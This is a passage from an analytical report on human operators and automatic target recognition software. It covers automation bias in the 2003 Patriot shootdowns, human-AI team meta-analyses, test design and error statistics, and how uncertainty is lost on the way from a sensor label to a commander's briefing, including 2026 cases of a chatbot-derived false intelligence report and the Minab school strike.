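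The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that explanations have reduced over-reliance under certain conditions but can also lead to blind trust, even among experts. One likely reason for the poor results is that people don't think hard about the explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

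An explanation of the software's label is most likely to help if it makes the label faster to check. For example, the software could show the part of the vehicle that distinguishes a T-72 from a T-90 next to reference pictures of both. The operator could then compare the shapes instead of judging whether the explanation sounds convincing. Designers should test the display with wrong labels as well as right ones, because an explanation that makes operators more confident in both doesn't help them spot the wrong ones.

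### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. The system had wrongly classified both as missiles.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an identification signal to the aircraft and received no reply, so they fired in self-defence, killing both people on the Tornado.

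Several safeguards had failed before the crew made that decision:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry said they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know.
- The Patriot battery could send encrypted identification signals but did not have the codes for the simpler signals that all coalition aircraft also used.
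- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that no single cause was to blame.

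The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, writes that the US batteries fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in 18% of their engagements, although Patriot shot down only two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties.

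Both figures are accurate, and they are consistent because enemy missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply because its identification equipment was broken, and one in 100 matched the flight path of a missile, while every missile matched and none replied. If the two problems occurred independently, the odds that a silent, matching object was a missile would be 100 × 100 / 4,000, or 2.5 to 1, leaving a 29% chance that it was friendly. The failure rates are invented and the base rate is approximate, but the example shows how two seemingly strong signs can still leave a serious risk of error.

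The actual identification equipment may have been worse. The Defense Science Board found that its encrypted mode performed "very poorly" and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. The missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of a hostile object than the crews may have assumed.

Hawley considers the shootdowns a result of automation bias but places much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but operator training and procedures did not include this information. The Army had gradually changed the crews' job from operating the system to supervising it, without preparing them for the new role. Major General Michael Vane, who requested Hawley's assessment, was concerned about the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation".

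Vigilance alone might not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew could see only a symbol, not the aircraft, and lacked the codes and data links that could have contradicted the system. They had little independent evidence for rejecting the classification, apart from the rarity of Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. Their clearest option was to wait, which would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

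Aegis gave the *Vincennes* crew correct data but no identification. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless present the case as the opposite of the Patriot one, with a crew rejecting the machine's correct identification. The *Vincennes* crew needed a clearer display of data they already had, while the Patriot crew needed information from outside their system.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also acknowledged that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks. A system that always waits for a person may be too slow in a heavy attack, but a system designed for heavy attacks can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. A Patriot battery therefore needs different procedures for the two situations, and someone has to recognise when to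 switch.

### Practising with wrong advice

The Army's inquiry into the shootdowns criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, according to Hawley. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had declined as a result.

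The Defense Science Board wanted simulations to include confusing situations and surprises. Simulations of recognition software should include wrong labels shown with high confidence, missing replies from friendly units, and targets that the software does not mark. Ordinary practice may contain too few such cases. If the software is wrong about 2% of objects and a trainee sees 50 in a session, the trainee will see one error on average and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

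Operators need more practice at catching the software's errors when it is highly reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Trainers can add extra errors to a simulation, but they should tell trainees that the error rate is higher than in the field. Otherwise, trainees may learn to distrust software that is usually right.

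Exercises also need correct labels that look doubtful. A trainee who learns to reject every surprising label will accept fewer wrong ones but also reject more correct ones. Trainers can check for this by recording the trainee's answer before and after the label appears, then counting how often a changed answer corrects an error and how often it introduces one.

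## Testing the operator and the machine together

An operator using accurate recognition software may still do worse than the software alone, so testers have to measure the two together as well as separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments in which people did different tasks with the same screen layout and AI advice that was right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

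The earlier example shows how this can happen. The software is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 objects, both are right on about 72, and they disagree on about 26. If the operator changes an answer only when they disagree, the pair could score anywhere from 72% to 98%. To beat the software alone, the operator has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

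Now suppose the operator is wrong about every object the software is wrong about. The two disagree on only 10 objects, and the software is right about all 10, so the pair cannot score above 90% however good the display is.

### When a pair beats its better member

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations of the scores.

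| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |

On average, people did better with the AI's advice than without it, but human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs lost accuracy on tasks that involve choosing from a fixed set of options, as target recognition usually does. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which fits the mixed results of the display experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

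Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages cannot predict how a particular display will perform. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also sets it slightly too high, because chance partly determines which score is higher. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. It also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI pairs did not beat the AI alone on unfamiliar examples, where human judgment might seem most valuable.

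Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. With feedback, human–AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

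No experiment in the collection directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, training with feedback should help operators. However, the less favourable results may better reflect operations, where feedback is rare.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine newer studies. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. Because the analysis covers generative AI and leaves out simple classifiers, it is a weaker guide to ATR than the 2024 analysis. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers caution that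 this association does not establish a cause.

Combining the operator's and the software's separate judgments may work better than giving the operator the software's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because they made different errors. Testers who have separate answers from the operator and the software can calculate, without more trials, how accurate the combined answers would have been.

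Where law or policy requires a person to decide, the practical alternative to using the operator and software together is the operator alone. Comparing the pair with the software alone is still useful because it shows how much good advice operators reject. Vaccaro and colleagues add that keeping a person may be worthwhile even if it somewhat lowers average accuracy, provided that person prevents rare and very harmful errors. Testers can check this only if they count those errors separately.

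### Running the same scenes three ways

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argue that a test has to separate the effect of the software from everything else that affects an analyst's work. They describe a demonstration of procedures for testing image analysis with and without assistance. The basic comparison is between the operator alone, the software alone, and both together, all on the same scenes.

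In a study by See and colleagues, each observer viewed the same radar images with and without cue boxes, with the order balanced. This controls for differences between people and between images, but an observer may remember a scene from the first round. Testers can avoid this by dividing the scenes into two matched halves. One group of operators views one half without the software and the other half with it, and a second group does the reverse. Every scene then appears in both conditions, but no operator sees it twice.

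A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the software version, the flagging threshold and the base rate that the software assumes.
2. Choose a rule for turning the software's scores into decisions, since a list of scores cannot be marked right or wrong. The rule should reflect the costs of the errors.
3. Train the operators, with feedback, until their scores stop improving.
4. Run the software alone on every scene.
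5. Run the operators with and without the software, in random order and with the time limits and other duties of the real job.
6. During the scored trials, give operators only as much feedback as they would get in the field.

If operators record an answer before the label appears, testers can see what the label changed. But answering first can make people rely on the label less, so a system that will not require a first answer in the field also needs to be tested without one.

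The scenes have to include the situations that cause trouble.

| Scene | What testers can learn |
|---|---|
| Correct label, with high or low confidence | Whether operators accept good advice |
| Wrong label with high confidence | Whether they catch a convincing error |
| Target with no mark | Whether they keep searching for themselves |
| Object missing from the library | Whether they answer "something else" or accept a familiar name |
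| Confidence that changes as the view changes | Whether they revise an earlier answer |
| No target | How many false alarms they raise |

The wrong labels used in a test should be the software's own mistakes wherever possible. If testers put false labels on randomly chosen images, many of those images will be clear views that an operator can easily check. The software is more likely to mislabel blurred or half-hidden vehicles, so a test with random false labels would overstate how well operators catch its errors.

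Realistic base rates are harder to arrange. With 50 launchers among 10,000 objects, a one-hour session at ten seconds per object would contain about two launchers. Showing 300 launchers at the same base rate would take 60,000 objects and 167 hours. Testers can instead measure hit rates with a set of scenes containing many targets, then run a long session with few targets to see whether operators stop searching carefully. Correcting the first set of results for the field base rate is not enough, because people may behave differently when targets are rare.

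### What to record

Overall accuracy can hide a bad trade-off between two kinds of error. The table compares two hypothetical displays, each tested on 1,000 objects, of which the software labels 900 correctly. Each object is either a target or not, so an operator who overrides a wrong label gives the right answer.

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 855 | 810 |
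| Correct labels overridden | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong labels overridden | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Final answers correct | 91.5% | 88.0% |

Operators caught more of the software's errors with display B, but they also rejected twice as many correct labels. If accepting a wrong label means firing on a friend, display B may still be the better choice. Testers therefore need to report all four counts and list errors about friendly and civilian objects separately.

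Testers also need to report hits and false alarms separately for each displayed confidence level. Operators might handle marks at 0.95 well but treat every mark at 0.60 as wrong, and an average would hide the difference. The test must be large, because 300 marks divided among five levels leave only 60 in each, and an accuracy of 90% measured on 60 marks is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Testers also need to calculate d' and c for each condition to distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a shift in bias.

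Tests should measure decision time as well as accuracy. In a 1997 experiment by Entin and Entin, which See and colleagues review, a recognition aid made people more accurate, but they took about 25% longer to decide. They may have spent some of the extra time calling up the aid's supporting information. An analyst could probably spare that time, but a gunner might not be able to.

Testers can measure workload with a questionnaire and with a second task, such as answering radio calls. To measure situation awareness, they can pause the scene, blank the screen and ask the operator where friendly units were and which way a vehicle was moving. An operator who loses track of a nearby friendly patrol fails the test, even if they identify every marked vehicle correctly.

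### Scoring people and software on one scale

The usual formula for d' needs a false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated for moving video because nobody can count the non-targets. Turner's *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (1995) avoids this problem by adapting a method that the US Air Force already used for ATR. The software lists possible targets with a confidence value for each. Testers rank the targets from highest to lowest confidence and draw a curve that moves up for each hit and right for each false alarm. The horizontal axis shows the average number of false alarms per report, so the method doesn't require a count of non-targets.

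Turner had twelve people search infrared video from low-level flights and rank their own detections in the same way. They also rated separate squares of the picture for the presence of a target, which let Turner calculate a form of d'. Across eight combinations of site and distance, d' correlated at 0.89 with the hit rate at two false alarms per report.

The agreement was much better at one site (0.99) than at the other (0.62), where one distance did not fit the pattern and Turner could not explain why. Each of the eight points was an average over all twelve people, so the results show that the two measures rank viewing conditions similarly, but not that they would rank individual operators similarly.

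Scores depend on what testers accept as a hit. Turner counted a response as correct if it fell inside a circle about nine times the area of the target, and a smaller circle would have turned some hits into false alarms. Testers therefore need to score people and software with the same circle. Scoring is harder with several sensors because testers have to match the true contents of the scene to each source, as Irvine, Mossing and colleagues (2002) point out in *Evaluation of fusion-based ATR technology*. If a net hides a vehicle from the camera but not from the radar, testers have to decide whether to count a miss against an operator who saw only the camera picture.

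### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose an operator and the software together misidentify a friendly vehicle with probability p. The chance of seeing no such error in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, testers need enough error-free trials to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is 299. A handy approximation is 3/p.

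| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 95 |
| 1% | 299 | about 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Only trials with a friendly vehicle count toward the rate at which the operator and machine together misidentify friendly vehicles. If one object in ten is friendly, a test needs about 2,990 objects to include 299 friendly vehicles, which would take more than eight hours at ten seconds per object. A test with only 299 objects would include about 30 friendly vehicles, and even if the operator and machine identified all of them correctly, their true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

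The trials also have to be independent. Twelve operators who each judge 25 friendly vehicles give 300 decisions, but one careless operator or one confusing image can produce several related errors. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per operator and ρ measures how similar each operator's results are. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.05, the 300 decisions are equivalent to about 136 independent ones, and an error-free test rules out only error rates above roughly 2.2%. Adding operators and scenes therefore helps more than giving the same people more trials.

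Comparing two displays takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, testers would need to show operators about 2,300 friendly vehicles with each display. Using the same scenes for both can reduce that number, but a comparison with twenty soldiers and a few dozen scenes is almost certain to miss such a difference.

Flight tests rarely come close to these numbers. Turner describes a 1993 trial of a recognition aid on an F-16 fighter, with 29 flights and four passes over the targets on each. Pilots used the aid on half the passes, or 58. Even with no wrong identifications, 58 passes counted as one observation each would have ruled out only error rates above about 5%. The trial produced only trends. Pilots also had instructions to follow the aid's recommendations, so the trial could not show when they would have overruled it.

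Flight tests can still reveal problems with vibration, glare or data links that laboratory tests would miss. But most of the evidence on rare errors has to come from recorded or simulated scenes.

### What ratings can show

Asking operators for their opinion takes much less work than running thousands of trials. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, a 1991 study by Becker, Hayes and Gorman, observers rated the tactical value of simulated recognition systems with different numbers of hits and false alarms. According to See and colleagues' review, none of the 16 systems in the first experiment scored above about 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50, and both found at least 70% of the targets with no more than one false alarm per image.

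The observers judged what they would accept without using the systems to find targets, so an aid below their cut-off might still have helped. See and colleagues also review a ship-identification experiment in which people did better with an aid even when it was right only half the time, though in a follow-up the gain at that level was not significant. Such an aid was still far better than guessing, because there were seven kinds of ship.

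A more recent US Army project tried to measure soldiers' trust in armed drones and four-legged robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop exercise, simulated battles and live firing. The researchers wrote new questions because existing trust surveys did not cover matters such as avoiding friendly fire.

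The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, on data from three of the events, which had 67 participants in total. The questions fell into four groups. The first concerned following the mission plan and working properly, the second concerned danger or negligence, and the third compared the device with a soldier. The fourth did not make sense as a measure of trust, because its questions were positive about trust but counted negatively. The researchers concluded that the survey might not be a clear measure of trust and that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

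The 114 soldiers used different equipment in different settings, so together they do not amount to a large test of one aid. None of the published results connects a trust score with correct identifications. The equipment also failed at times. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, which gave soldiers a good reason for low trust unrelated to recognition.

Ratings also do not always match performance. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers four crews who controlled armed robotic vehicles in live gunnery. Three crews scored at least 600 out of 700, but the operators rated the vehicle's trustworthiness an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The crews had done many tasks by hand, so their high scores do not prove that the automation worked well. Gunners also rated the self-driving feature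 poorly although they had not used it, perhaps because they had heard the operators complain.

Operators' opinions are good evidence of whether they will use a system, what annoys them and what information they lack. But operators can judge only the errors they notice, so their opinions don't reliably show whether the system improves decisions. Suppose the software makes ten mistakes and the operator spots four. A new display that hides two of those four would probably earn a better rating, even though the operator and software together would make two more errors. Preference ratings can help designers choose between designs once performance tests have shown that the displays perform equally well.

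### Retesting after an update

A software update can make the machine more accurate but the operator and machine together less accurate. In the earlier example, half the objects are in the open, where the software is right about 95% of the time. The other half are under trees, where the software is right about 55% of the time and the operator about 75%. Suppose the operator has learned to follow the software only in the open, so the pair is right about 85% of the time overall. The new version is right about 85% of the time in both places, up from an average of about 75%, but if the operator keeps the same habits, the pair's accuracy falls to about 80%.

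| Version | Software alone | Operator using the old habit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 75% | 85% |
| New | 85% | 80% |

The software has gained ten percentage points but the pair has lost five, because the operator now follows the software where it has become worse and ignores it where it has improved. The update would have passed a test of the software alone. Another reason to retest the pair is that an update can make the software better than the operator, and in the meta-analysis, pairs tended to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was better than the person.

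Developers can test a new version in stages to save time. They first run the old and new versions on a stored set of scenes and list every object that only the old version labels correctly. They also check calibration in each type of terrain. If the errors, confidence values or number of marks have changed noticeably, operators need to repeat the three-way test and learn where the new version fails. Developers also need to test with operators when only the display changes, even if every score stays the same.

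Some scenes should stay hidden from the developers. If they adjust each version until it passes a test they have already seen, a good score no longer shows how well the software will handle new scenes. Error-free trials with an old version don't automatically count towards the 299 for a new one.

### Logging use and finding the truth

A useful log lets investigators reconstruct what the operator saw. It needs the original sensor data, the software version, all the class scores, the values and marks on the screen, and the time of each change. It also needs the operator's answer, any override and what happened next. If only the final label is saved, investigators can't tell whether the software was wrong, the display was late or the operator rejected good advice.

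Automatic logs don't record what people say to each other. In the Army project, Mezzacappa and colleagues attached audio recorders and body cameras to soldiers during exercises and filmed them planning missions and reviewing the results. Such recordings could show, for instance, that an operator doubted a label but accepted it because a commander was in a hurry. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI calls for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the software's confidence and feedback from users.

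The log can show what the operator decided, but often nobody learns what the object was. A vehicle may drive away, or a strike may leave wreckage that no one can inspect. See and colleagues recall that there was no evidence from the Persian Gulf War that even one of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers was destroyed. Agreement between the operator and the software doesn't establish what the object was, since both may be wrong. If developers treat labels that operators accepted as correct and train on them, the next version may learn the same errors.

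The cases where the unit later learns what an object was can also be misleading. Suppose operators accept 200 labels in a month, and the unit later confirms the identity of 50 of the objects, of which 45 had the right label. That is 90% accuracy, but these may have been the easiest objects to identify. Accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%, depending on the other 150. If the unit had picked the 50 at random and identified them all, it could be 95% confident that overall accuracy was between roughly 78% and 97%.

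Units can learn more by setting aside some sensor time or expert analysis to check a random sample of cases. The sample has to include objects that operators dismissed and areas that the software left unmarked, because reviewing only accepted labels cannot reveal a launcher that both the operator and the software missed.

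## Passing uncertainty on to commanders

Commanders usually have to decide from a map symbol, a line on a target list or a sentence in a briefing. Each of these has room for much less than the software's original report, and people often leave out the uncertainty first. A full log lets investigators work out why a label was wrong, but only after the commander has decided.

### One tank, from sensor to briefing

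The software's report on the tank at the edge of the wood gave 0.80 for "tank" and 0.48 for "T-72", with a 90% position error of 20 metres. It also recorded that branches hid the lower hull. The table shows that report passing through an imaginary headquarters.

| Stage | What the next person receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software's report | All scores, position error, time, track and image quality | Nothing |
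| Operator's screen | A box with "T-72" and "tank 0.80" | The T-90 score, the other classes and the hidden hull |
| Operator's message | "Probable T-72, edge of wood, 14:32" | All the numbers |
| Map symbol | A red diamond with a tank icon, at one exact point | "Probable" and the position error |
| Target list | "Tank, hostile", with coordinates | The sensor and the time of the sighting |
| Briefing | "Enemy armour is holding the wood" | The fact that one camera saw one vehicle once |

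Two of these steps also added details that the camera's results did not support. The operator's message called the vehicle a "probable T-72", but "probable" fits the 0.80 score for a tank of any type, and the score for a T-72 was only 0.48. The red diamond then marked the tank as an enemy, although an infrared image cannot show whose tank it is. If other intelligence gives a 90% chance that any tank in this area belongs to the enemy, the chance of an enemy tank is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, and the chance of an enemy T-72 is 43%.

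Adding up sightings causes another error. Suppose the briefing officer counts four tank symbols, each from a label with a calibrated score of 0.80, and reports "four tanks". If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are tanks is 0.80⁴, or 41%. The chance that at least three are tanks is 82%. The officer could instead report "at least three tanks, about 80% likely", which takes hardly longer to say and gives a count that is twice as likely to be right.

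Giving probability words fixed meanings helps a little. The US intelligence community's standard for written analysis defines "probable" as 55–80% and "roughly even chance" as 45–55%. An operator who followed it would have written "roughly even chance of a T-72". But this doesn't help if the next person replaces the sentence with a symbol.

### What a map symbol can carry

NATO forces draw symbols according to a standard called APP-6, and the US military has a closely related one, MIL-STD-2525. The icon inside a symbol shows what the object is, and the frame around the icon shows the object's standard identity, a judgment about whose side it is on. Recent versions of the standards use these frames for objects on land.

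| Standard identity | Meaning | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet | Yellow, four lobes, broken outline |
| Unknown | Somebody evaluated it and could not identify it | Yellow, four lobes |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly | Blue rectangle, broken outline |
| Friend | Friendly | Blue rectangle |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green square |
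| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its features, behaviour, origin or nationality | Red diamond, broken outline |
| Hostile | Judged to be a threat or an enemy | Red diamond |

ATR scores cover an object's type, not its allegiance, so they belong with the icon rather than the frame. A high score for "tank" alone should never produce a red diamond. Even a correct "hostile" label does not by itself authorise an attack, because authorisation depends on the rules of engagement and the law.

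The categories also have no agreed probabilities. One headquarters may call an object "suspect" at 30% and another at 70%, and both draw the same broken red diamond. On a crowded map, only the gaps in the outline distinguish "suspect" from "hostile". The standards also use a broken outline for planned or expected positions.

Both standards leave room for short text around the symbol, including the date and time, the type of equipment and an evaluation rating. The rating is a letter for how reliable the source is, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for how credible the information is, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that reliability or credibility cannot be judged. Intelligence staffs designed this scale mainly for human sources, and it suits software poorly. The same software might deserve a B in open country and a D under trees,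 and a letter cannot show a commander whether the main alternative to a T-72 is a T-90 or a bus. Units also often hide the text to keep the map readable.

### One image that looks like three confirmations

A rating of 1 requires other sources, but reports can seem to come from separate sources when they do not. Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether a vehicle beside a bridge is a missile launcher, and existing intelligence gives a 50% chance that it is.

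1. At 09:10 the software labels the vehicle "launcher" in a radar image and puts a symbol on the shared map.
2. At 09:40 an image analyst opens the same image, sees the label, agrees with it and sends a written report.
3. At 10:15 a neighbouring unit notices the symbol and mentions a launcher at the bridge in its daily summary.

By 11:00 a staff officer has a map symbol, an analyst's report and another unit's summary. All three are based on the same image, although each comes from a different organisation and has a different time on it.

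Suppose the image is four times as likely to look this way if the vehicle is a launcher than if it is not. The odds then rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the officer treats the three reports as independent and gives each the same weight, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. That exceeds the 98% threshold for using force in the earlier cost example, even though nobody has looked at the vehicle a second time.

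The error is larger when launchers are rare. If the starting odds are 1 to 10, the image raises the chance of a launcher to 29%, but counting it three times raises it to 86%.

If the analyst judged the image independently, their agreement might double the odds, and the correct figure would be 89%. The written report does not show whether they did.

The same problem affects positions. If three reports each give a position error of 20 metres and the map software averages them as if they were independent, it will show an error of 20/√3, or about 11.5 metres. The area expected to contain the launcher will then be a third of its true size and may wrongly exclude the house next door.

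Repetition can also raise the scores from recognition software that adjusts for context. If the program uses its own earlier symbol as context, it will score the same vehicle higher next time, and the higher score will appear to confirm the first.

The remedy is mostly to label each report with the number of the image it came from, and to keep that number on any report based on it. The map software can then group the three reports and count the image once. This fails if somebody retypes a report without its number. It also doesn't catch two images taken a second apart, which have different numbers but are likely to contain the same errors.

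When nobody knows whether two reports share a source, the cautious choice is to use only the stronger one instead of multiplying them. That gives the correct 80% in this example, though it discards evidence when the reports are independent. For positions, engineers can use covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming that their errors are unrelated. Given three copies of the same position, it leaves the error at 20 metres.

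### Testing uncertainty labels on a shared map

Map specialists recognised long ago that drawing uncertainty was only part of the task. In 2005 the geographer Alan MacEachren and colleagues reviewed ways to show uncertain information on maps and identified seven unsolved research challenges, with particular attention to decision making.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes one of the few tests to put uncertain target identities on a common operational picture. The researchers used the Tactical Awareness Kit (TAK), map software that shows units and targets to everyone on a network. OneSAF, a US Army simulation program, moved the objects on the map. The scenario paused at decision points so the researchers could measure what users understood about the situation.

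One study compared two ways of showing how likely each identity was: a label that always displayed the probabilities, and a dot that users had to hover over to read the details. The labels gave users the highest situational awareness. The study notes that they required no extra action, so users read all the relevant probabilities.

This result makes sense, because people can easily forget to check information they can't see, especially when a symbol already looks certain. Hovering also takes time. At two seconds each, checking 200 objects would take nearly seven minutes. Touchscreens need some other gesture to show the details, and the details will be missing from a screenshot pasted into a briefing.

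The study acknowledges that it had few users and only two designs. A gain in awareness is not enough to support its wider claim that showing uncertainty well leads to "better-informed and sounder decisions". In the earlier experiment on Army teams, people who shared all their information reported less awareness but were about as fast as the others, so awareness and speed do not always change together.

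Permanent labels may also stop working on a busy map. Two hundred objects with three scores each would put 600 numbers on the screen. A designer could keep permanent labels for objects on a target list and those with a plausible civilian identity, and mark the rest with only a broken outline. The study did not test this compromise, but researchers could test it with the same method, since OneSAF can rerun the same scenario with a different display.

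### The Chinese ship

Two events in the US war with Iran in 2026 show what can happen when information reaches commanders without its history. Neither is known to have involved an ATR classification error, and public accounts of both come mainly from unnamed sources.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence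 and called off the operation.

They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked it about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with classified signals intelligence. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer in the usual format for such reports. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that nobody has established whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

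One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account is detailed but relies on anonymous sources.

The chatbot was working from documents and intercepted signals, and no account mentions software classifying an image of the ship. The case resembles ATR in how the output was reformatted. Readers of a standard intelligence report reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Although the format correctly identified the organisation that issued this report, it was misleading about the work behind it. A map symbol can mislead in the same way, since a red diamond looks the same whether it comes from an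 unchecked label or a week of surveillance.

A line such as "AI identified the cargo; nobody has checked this against the manifest" might have stopped the report on the first day. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard in the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information, so the analyst may have had no rule requiring such a line.

The check that eventually worked was a review of the original intelligence. Rereading the finished report more carefully would probably not have helped, because the report presumably made sense.

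### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported at least 175. According to most accounts, the majority of the dead were children.

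Reuters reported in March that a US military investigation had found US forces likely to be responsible for the strike on an Iranian girls' school. The Business Standard's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* carries that report, in which two sources said that old targeting data might have caused the strike. According to Just Security, a law and security journal, the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and still labelled the building as part of a military installation. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the data to produce the coordinates without checking them against current images or intelligence.

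Accounts differ on what the record contained. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or the record was wrong.

The database apparently showed that the information was old. According to Harici, a Turkish news site, CNN's sources described automatic warnings in the system officers used to develop targets, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined the strike list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the same sources' claim that officials bypassed repeated warnings that the information needed rechecking. If this is right, the age of the data was known at one stage but did not affect the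 decision at the next, so displaying a warning was not enough.

People later in the process may not have known there was anything to doubt. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school there. But reviewers with only the old information would have had "little reason to doubt" that the area was military.

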